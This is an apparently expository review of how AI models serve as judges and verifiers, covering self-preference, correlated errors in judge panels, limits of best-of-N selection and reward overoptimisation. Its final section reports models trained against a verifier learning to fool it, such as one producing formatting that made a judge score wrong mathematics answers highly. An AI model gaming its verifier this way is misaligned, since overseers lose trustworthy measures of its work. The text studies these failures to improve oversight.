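A model might be lenient with its own mistakes for two reasons. It may lack the knowledge or skill to see what is wrong (*inability*), or it may rate its own work above equally good work from others (*self-preference*). Any equally capable judge that did not write the answer should do better if the problem is self-preference. A new judge helps with inability only if it knows or can find out something that the first model could not.

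The higher odds in VeriMap look like self-preference, but a model's inability to detect its own mistakes would also produce them. Suppose a model locates fluid on the left when it is on the right. It will answer "left" and later approve that answer. If another model wrongly answers "both sides", the first model will reject that answer because it conflicts with its own reading. The first model therefore approves its own mistake and rejects the other model's, without recognising its own work or favouring it.

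The same reasoning applies to correct answers, and Jin and colleagues found that the models approved their own correct answers more readily than those of other models, by 5 to 14 percentage points. The gap was about 7 points larger for wrong answers on average, but it varied so much between models that the average is a weak guide. The researchers say they have not identified the cause.

Self-preference is *legitimate* when a judge picks its own answer over another model's because it is better, and *illegitimate* when it picks its own even though the other is better. Telling the two apart requires ground truth about which answer is better. In the best-known early study, published in 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models could recognise their own news summaries, and that those better at recognising them also favoured them more. But the study had no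 ground truth, because there is no agreed way to say which of two decent summaries is better, so some of the preference may have been legitimate.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose between their own answers and another model's in mathematics, factual questions and code, where correctness can be checked. Strong models chose their own answers more often than weak ones did, mostly because their answers were better. They made fewer mistakes but were worse at recognising the ones they made. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

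That 86% is illegitimate self-preference by the definition above, but it doesn't prove favouritism. The judge could not solve these problems, so it might have accepted a wrong answer from any source just as easily.

### Comparing with other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took questions where the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for that answer. Self-preference can't explain a vote for the third model's answer, so the difference between the two probabilities measures how much the judge favours itself.

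The results below, from several of the paper's 54 combinations of judge and task, show how much this difference varies. The first two differences are statistically significant, and the other four give no evidence of self-preference.

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
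| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Mathematics | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | General knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Self-preference remained statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations. In the 50 that didn't use news summaries, judges gave their own worse answers an average probability of 38.8%, only 4.8 percentage points more than they gave another model's. So most of the apparent favouritism was a general difficulty in judging hard questions. The paper's abstract and introduction use its headline figure of 89.6% to mean different things, so these averages from the results tables are a safer guide.

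On the news summaries, which come from Panickssery and colleagues' study, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to vote for an inferior summary if another model had written it than if they had written it themselves. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics results, because a language model decided which summaries were inferior and the replacement summaries came from only a few models.

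Some of the largest differences were for the largest models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, although the Qwen result for mathematics is based on only 20 questions. All of the judges are now old, and self-preference in current models may be stronger than the 4.8-point average.

Inability could also look like favouritism if the third model's answer is wrong in a different way. The judge might reject that answer because it conflicts with its own mistaken view, as in the example of the two lungs. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with only those replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. This suggests that the remaining preference is not just agreement with a wrong conclusion, though a judge might still find its own reasoning for that conclusion easier to follow.

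### Newer judges and other yardsticks

Studies of more recent models report much larger effects, but they use a different baseline. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.94 positions (GPT-5.6 Sol).

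Comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer is a good way to rule out that a model ranks itself highly only because it writes well. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also put it near the top, so its bias came to 0.97 positions. The method cannot rule out that judges apply different standards. If a model's standard for a good medical answer includes listing every possible cause, it will write answers that do this and rank them highly, whoever wrote them. The review by physicians is unfinished, so the study has no ground truth, and some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher than the others did.

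Judges' bias towards their own answers does not seem to come from recognising a name. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 positions. The choice of measure matters more. GPT-5.6 Terra was a harsh marker, scoring its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet it ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

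*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), tested twelve judges on yes-or-no questions that a program could settle, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether a piece of code would pass a particular test. They compared how often each judge approved its own failures with how often it approved those of unrelated models. With the code, most judges were significantly more lenient towards themselves, and GPT-5's false acceptance rate was 20 times higher for its own failures. With the simple writing instructions, only two of the twelve showed a statistically significant effect.

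The factor of 20 needs careful interpretation because the ratio has a small denominator. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the code tests overall, so it accepted few failures from other models. Pombal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to judge. They grouped the code by how many verdicts the judges got wrong, and GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. But the ratio for the open model GPT-oss-120B dropped from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is no clear sign of bias.

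Even this control measures how hard an answer is for judges in general to assess, not how hard it is for the model that wrote it. When a strong programmer's code fails a test, the programmer has often misunderstood something, and the same misunderstanding will make the code look right to them on review. GPT-5 could therefore be far more lenient with its own bugs than with other models' bugs without preferring its own work. That would also explain why the effect was so much weaker for instructions like avoiding commas, where there is little to misunderstand.

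### Style, belief and the word "your"

If models do favour their own work, they might be responding to its style. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) looked for a preference for their own text in data from a 2025 study by Walter Laurito and colleagues. In that study, five models chose between human and AI-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The models generally preferred the AI-written text. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But after allowing for how appealing each model's writing was and how much each model liked AI-written text, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which is within the range of chance. The data would probably have revealed an effect of 3.4 points or more.

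This result is not evidence about errors, since neither description was right or wrong. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which creates a commercial interest in whether models share the same taste. The reanalysis also covers another published experiment, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a source and one written by a model. The preference for a model's own passage was 14.8 points. A passage that a model writes to answer a question contains the answer the model would already give, whereas the product descriptions all drew on the same facts. Four models provide only weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that the effect comes from agreement about content rather than from style.

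*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels saying whose choices they were, the judges showed no overall preference for their own, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. That result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and the same analysis with all ten found a small preference of 0.18 points.

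The researchers then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, with an average of about 4.9, compared with 4.5 for work labelled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection didn't affect the scores. This seems to conflict with the medical study, where naming the authors slightly reduced the bias. One possible reason is that "your own" is unambiguous, while a model shown a list of product names may not connect one of them with itself.

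A label of this kind is easy to remove by starting a fresh conversation that does not mention the author. VeriMap's models checked work this way and still approved most of their mistakes.

The evidence that models are unable to spot errors is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they favour their own work. Models repeat their own errors when they solve a problem again, and they often accept other models' wrong answers to questions they cannot solve themselves. The measured favouritism is a few points on average when a model's wrong answers are compared with other models' equally wrong answers, more than a full rank when its opinions are compared with other judges', and undetectable when it chooses between product descriptions. Some of this favouritism is probably real, especially in the strongest models. But hiding the author's name or training a judge to be impartial would not solve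 the larger problem, because an impartial judge will still approve an error it cannot see.

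## Does a second model, or a panel of models, solve the problem?

A second model might catch errors that the first cannot catch in its own work. Some systems use a *panel*, in which several model judges vote on each artefact and the majority decides. How much either arrangement helps depends on *correlated errors*, which are errors that two models make on the same items more often than expected by chance.

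### What a vote can remove

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers, and their mistakes are independent. All three accept a given wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%. The majority therefore accepts 10.4% of wrong answers, about half as many as a single judge.

Now suppose that all three judges accept the same 15% of wrong answers, perhaps because they learned the same misconception. Each judge still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, so it accepts about 5.9% of the rest. If the judges make those remaining errors independently, a majority vote rejects nearly all of the rest but accepts the whole 15%, for a false acceptance rate of 15.8%.

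| Who must accept the answer | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, 15% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three judges | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Five of nine judges | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| All three judges | 0.8% | 15.0% |

Testing the judges one at a time would give the same results for both panels. More judges or a stricter rule can bring the first panel's rate of accepting wrong answers close to zero, but neither can bring the second panel's rate below 15%. A stricter rule also rejects more correct answers. If each of three judges independently rejects 10% of correct answers, requiring all three to accept an answer would reject 27% of them.

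Unlike the rounds of Freivalds' test, different language models cannot be assumed to err independently, since they learn from overlapping text by similar methods.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, first proposed in 1978, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

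Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

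Each version was very reliable. Six never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight versions failed at once. If all 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them actually had, eight would have failed together only about once in five billion tests.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that even people who work alone tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar.

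Some supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that independence cannot be assumed, and that no experiment could confirm it at the reliability life-critical software needs. Extra versions may still help, but multiplying their failure rates together overstates how much. The question matters again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and people have started to experiment with them, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

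### Why a judge overrates weaker models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' mistakes. It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among each question's three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

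Models from the same company or built on the same design agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two accurate models that both answer a question correctly are counted as sharing a mistake if the key is wrong.

Shared mistakes distort a model judge's scores. Suppose a judge marks another model's 100 answers by comparing them with its own. The judge gets 80 questions right, and the other model gets 60 right. Both are wrong on 15 questions, so the judge is wrong on five that the weaker model got right. It marks those five answers wrong and credits the other 55 correct ones. If the two models' wrong answers matched only by chance, the judge would also credit five of the 15 shared failures, giving the weaker model its true score of 60. If 60% matched, the judge would credit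 nine, and the weaker model would score 64.

A stronger model has the opposite problem. If it gets 90 questions right, including 15 that the judge gets wrong, the judge credits only 75 of its correct answers. If the judge also credits three mistakes it shares with the model, the model scores 78 instead of 90. In real data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

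### Measuring how alike two models are

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ<sub>p</sub> = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the two models give to each option. *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time on questions with four options. By chance they would both be right 36% of the time and choose the same wrong option 5.3% of the time, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is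 0.413. If they agree 65% of the time, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.40. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and one means they agree completely.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Because the bias extends to similar models, barring a model from judging its own answers would not prevent it.

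They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that continues, independent judges will become harder to find as people come to rely on them more.

### Votes among newer models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model.

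The vote did beat the average model, which scored 74.6%. Nobody can tell which model is best without an answer key, so a vote is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model to trust.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions.

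Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested models on graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Without options, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions, although a panel of model judges graded those answers and may have made mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that also has no answer options, all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). Voting cannot produce the right answer to such a problem, because it only chooses among the answers the models gave.

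The correlations between pairs of models had predicted a rate of only 2.3%. Pairwise figures don't determine how often a whole panel fails together, so the only way to know is to measure the panel itself. If three judges each fail on half of all items, and any two fail together on a quarter, as they would if their failures were independent, all three might fail together on an eighth of the items, on a quarter, or on none.

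### Nine judges, two votes

A panel's correlation can be turned into an *effective number of votes*, which is the number of independent judges that would carry the same information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated it for nine judges from seven developers:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding similar judges could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

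The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. The ground truth was the majority opinion of 100 people on questions where people often disagree, so some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. But on a separate test with more definite answers, the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes and scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

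Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are right when the work is subjective. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why students had gone wrong in 100 mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human raters' final diagnoses. The two human raters had scored only about 0.59 with each other before they discussed their differences, so the human standard was itself uncertain, which a user could not have known from the models' agreement alone.

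*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar weakness in repeated answers from a single model. Across 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, a model's agreement with itself only weakly predicted whether its answers were correct. This agreement was least useful for the most consistent leading model, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

### Does a judge from another developer help?

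Choosing a judge from a different developer is popular, but it helps less than that popularity would lead you to expect. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Manrique and colleagues also found that models' answers clustered by ability rather than by developer.

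Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why the gain is small. If two judges accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of wrong claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

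For two judges that each accept 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Reducing the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but both judges improve so that each accepts 15%, that share falls to 6.8%. A more accurate judge can therefore help more than a less similar one.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9%) as when they came from the same family (9.8%). With another type of classifier, this happened slightly more often for pairs from different families (8.9%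 compared with 8.4%).

However, some strong models do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The scores of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in the study, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90. These scores measure deviation rather than correctness, so the result cannot be compared directly with Kohli's, but it is a reason to test a particular pair on the intended task rather than assume the two models are alike.

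### When more votes make the result worse

Voting amplifies the majority view. A large panel will almost always accept a wrong answer that fools 75% of judges and reject one that fools only 5%. Whether this helps also depends on how reliably the panel accepts correct answers.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the exact condition. Let *F*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>1</sub> be the shares of wrong and correct answers that one judge accepts, and *F*<sub>k</sub> and *T*<sub>k</sub> the shares that a majority of *k* judges accepts. For a given task, more votes lower the share of accepted answers that are correct when

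*F*<sub>k</sub>/*F*<sub>1</sub> > *T*<sub>k</sub>/*T*<sub>1</sub>.

Voting does harm when it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers each fool 75% of judges, and the other 40% each fool 5%. One judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%. Suppose all judges accept the same 90% of correct answers and reject the rest, so voting doesn't change that rate. If 40% of all answers are correct, the share of correct answers among those accepted falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

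Iyengar checked the condition on published verdicts from eight model judges. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises only slightly, from 12.0% to 12.3%. The cost of the eight extra calls, which bring no benefit, is a larger loss than this increase.

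On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method helped. Nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call, and 7% more correct ones. When the system chose among 64 candidate answers, nine calls raised its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. Errors were correlated in both cases, but on GPQA most judges rejected enough of the wrong answers for a vote to help. The only way to find out which case applies is to test the judges on a sample with known answers.

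### When a second reviewer helps

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model as a code reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard problems from programming contests. A reviewer, either the other model or the same one, then read the problem and the draft and returned a final program. The reviewer could not run code. Hidden tests decided whether each program was correct.

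| Who wrote the draft | Correct without review | Correct after Claude's review | Correct after Codex's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |

Reviews by Claude and Codex both improved Codex's drafts, but neither improved Claude's. Claude's review of Codex's drafts produced a net gain of 21 correct programs, but Codex gained 15 by reviewing its own, so most of the benefit did not require a second model. Codex's gain from self-review is a much better result than early studies of self-correction found. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it sometimes replaced a working program with a faulty one.

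The experiment mixes checking with solving, because every reviewer had to return a complete program. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems at about $0.23 each. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, the two models solved 89.7% at about $0.44 each. A reviewer that ignored the draft and wrote its own program would have done about as well. At least one of the fixes only removed formatting that had stopped the grader from reading the program. The results support using the stronger model as the reviewer, but they do not show that two models together can find errors that the stronger one would miss.

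Chen's results give some evidence that combining different models helps when their abilities are similar. On a difficult set of general questions, he compared votes among different models of similar accuracy with votes among repeated answers from the best model. With three votes on each side, the different models did better by 2.7 percentage points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for answers from the same model. But when he combined three models without matching their ability, the vote was on average 10 points worse than the best model of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it.

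### Giving better judges more weight

If judges differ in quality, a panel can give the better ones more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents *Weaver*, a system that combines scores from many imperfect judges and *reward models*, models trained to score answers. A Llama 3.3 70B model wrote many candidate answers to each question, and Weaver chose the one with the best combined score. Across several reasoning and mathematics tasks, its choices were right 87.7% of the time on average, about the same as OpenAI's stronger o3-mini (86.7%). Weaver also did clearly better than giving every judge and reward model the same weight.

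Learning how much weight to give each verifier normally takes thousands of labelled answers. Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how many answers are correct. It estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree with one another. This works if, among correct answers and among incorrect ones, one verifier's errors don't predict another's, because then two verifiers can agree unusually often only if both are accurate. But if two verifiers share a misconception, their agreement on wrong answers also looks like accuracy, and Weaver may give them more weight than a third verifier that is right.

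This may be one reason the results vary by task. Iyengar found that the answer Weaver scored highest was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for ordinary model judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a more favourable average, which includes a smaller selection of GPQA questions.

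Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels or any assumption of independence. They ask two models about a pair of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. One of the claims must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share a mistake. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, these contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent, so detecting its error requires ground truth.

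## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass a verifier?

Model answers cost little to generate, so many systems produce dozens of candidates and submit one that the verifier accepts. Others train the model on the verifier's verdicts. In both cases, the verifier's measured error rates no longer reliably indicate how often the final outputs are wrong. Those rates come from a sample of ordinary outputs, whereas the outputs people use were selected or trained to pass the verifier, including any wrong ones it failed to catch.

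### Picking one answer from many

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the simplest version. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right, *t* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate. The system makes *N* independent attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, or fails if the verifier accepts none.

An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*. It is accepted, right or wrong, with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). The verifier therefore rejects all *N* attempts with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and otherwise the submitted answer is correct with probability *a*/*s*. So

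success = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches one and success approaches *a*/*s*, the *precision ceiling*. This is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which was 92.3% in the example of 1,000 patches. More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but they don't change that share.

If a model is right 30% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, then 27% of the model's answers are both correct and accepted (*a* = 0.27) and 41% are accepted overall (*s* = 0.41). The ceiling on accuracy is *a*/*s*, or 65.9%. If the verifier accepts only 2% of wrong answers, the ceiling rises to 95.1%.

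| Attempts | At least one is correct | Success, 20% false acceptance | Success, 2% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 52.3% | 60.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 65.5% | 91.7% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 65.9% | 95.1% |

With the weaker verifier, going from ten attempts to thirty adds 0.4 percentage points, while switching to the better verifier adds 26. With only one attempt, either verifier makes results worse, because it rejects some correct answers and there are no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar found this with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering single patches through a model judge cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

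The formula applies to one problem at a time, and the ceiling is much lower for hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the weaker verifier's ceiling is 4.3%. Three hundred attempts will include at least one correct answer 95% of the time, but on average the verifier will accept about three correct answers and about 60 wrong ones.

Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a collection of competition questions, in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With thousands of attempts, this share, called *coverage*, reaches 98%. Submitting the model's most common answer still succeeds only about 43% of the time, because extra attempts don't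 help when the most common answer is wrong.

### A better generator gets more past the same tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how an imperfect verifier limits the gains from retrying on coding problems. They used the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger hidden test suites as ground truth. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. For several weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries would match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

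They also assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed and a reward to correct ones. When the penalty was at least as large as the reward, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. The easy problems are solved in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where most programs that pass are wrong. For some weak models and high penalties, the best number of attempts was zero.

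Iyengar repeated the analysis with 17 models and found what looks like the opposite. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both results can hold because they measure different things. Suppose a weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right and 1.5% of its 900 wrong ones pass. Then about 14 of the 114 programs that pass are wrong, or 12%. If a strong model gets 900 right and 31% of its 100 wrong ones pass, 31 of the 931 that pass are wrong, or 3.3%. The strong model's passing programs are safer to use, although the tests are much worse at catching its mistakes.

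Model judges also miss a larger share of mistakes when the generator is better, as Song and colleagues' work on the generation-verification gap suggested. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators, one verifier's false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generators improved. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, reports these figures.

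Iyengar found a partial remedy for verifiers that give a score. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a large Llama model than from a small one. The difference disappeared when he reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This remedy can't be used with pass-or-fail tests because they have no pass mark to adjust.

### Choosing the highest score

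Many systems submit the candidate that the verifier scores highest. Success then depends on how accurate the verifier's highest scores are, and a large search will find the candidates that the verifier overrates most.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing among up to 2,048 candidate programs. A single random program earned an average true score of 0.079. Choosing by running the programs raised this steadily to 0.831 as the number of candidates grew. With a learned verifier, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, slightly better than a random program, even though the verifier's own score for the chosen program kept rising.

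### When the model learns from the verdicts

Selecting outputs with a verifier does not change the model that generates them, but training does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can raise the verifier's false acceptance rate even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose it accepts 20 of 1,000 wrong answers, a rate of 2%, and all 20 are of the same unusual kind. Those answers earn full reward, so the model produces more of them. If it ends up producing nothing else, the rate is 100%.

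Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this *overoptimisation* in 2022. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the true goal, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

Newer experiments use actual correctness in place of the stand-in goal. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with another small model as the judge, scoring each answer from 1 to 5. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and, for the larger trained model, ended near zero. The model had learned to write formatting that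 made the judge score answers wrongly, even though the judge was given the correct answer to every problem.

| Training | 0.5-billion model: correct | 1.5-billion model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge's score alone | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge's score, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge's score, with gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
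| Comparison of the final answer with the known one | 52.1% | 72.9% |

*Gradient regularisation* steers training away from answers whose score would shift sharply if the answer changed slightly, on the theory that such peaks in the score are usually the judge's mistakes. It recovered most of the loss for the larger model. A simple comparison with the known answer still did better without either safeguard.

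A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether a model trained against it will learn to fool it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small verifier to recognise more correct answers, and it improved on every average they measured. But when they used it to train another model, the verifier's reward surged after about 450 steps, while the reward according to GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with human graders, fell steeply. The original, less accurate verifier caused no such collapse.

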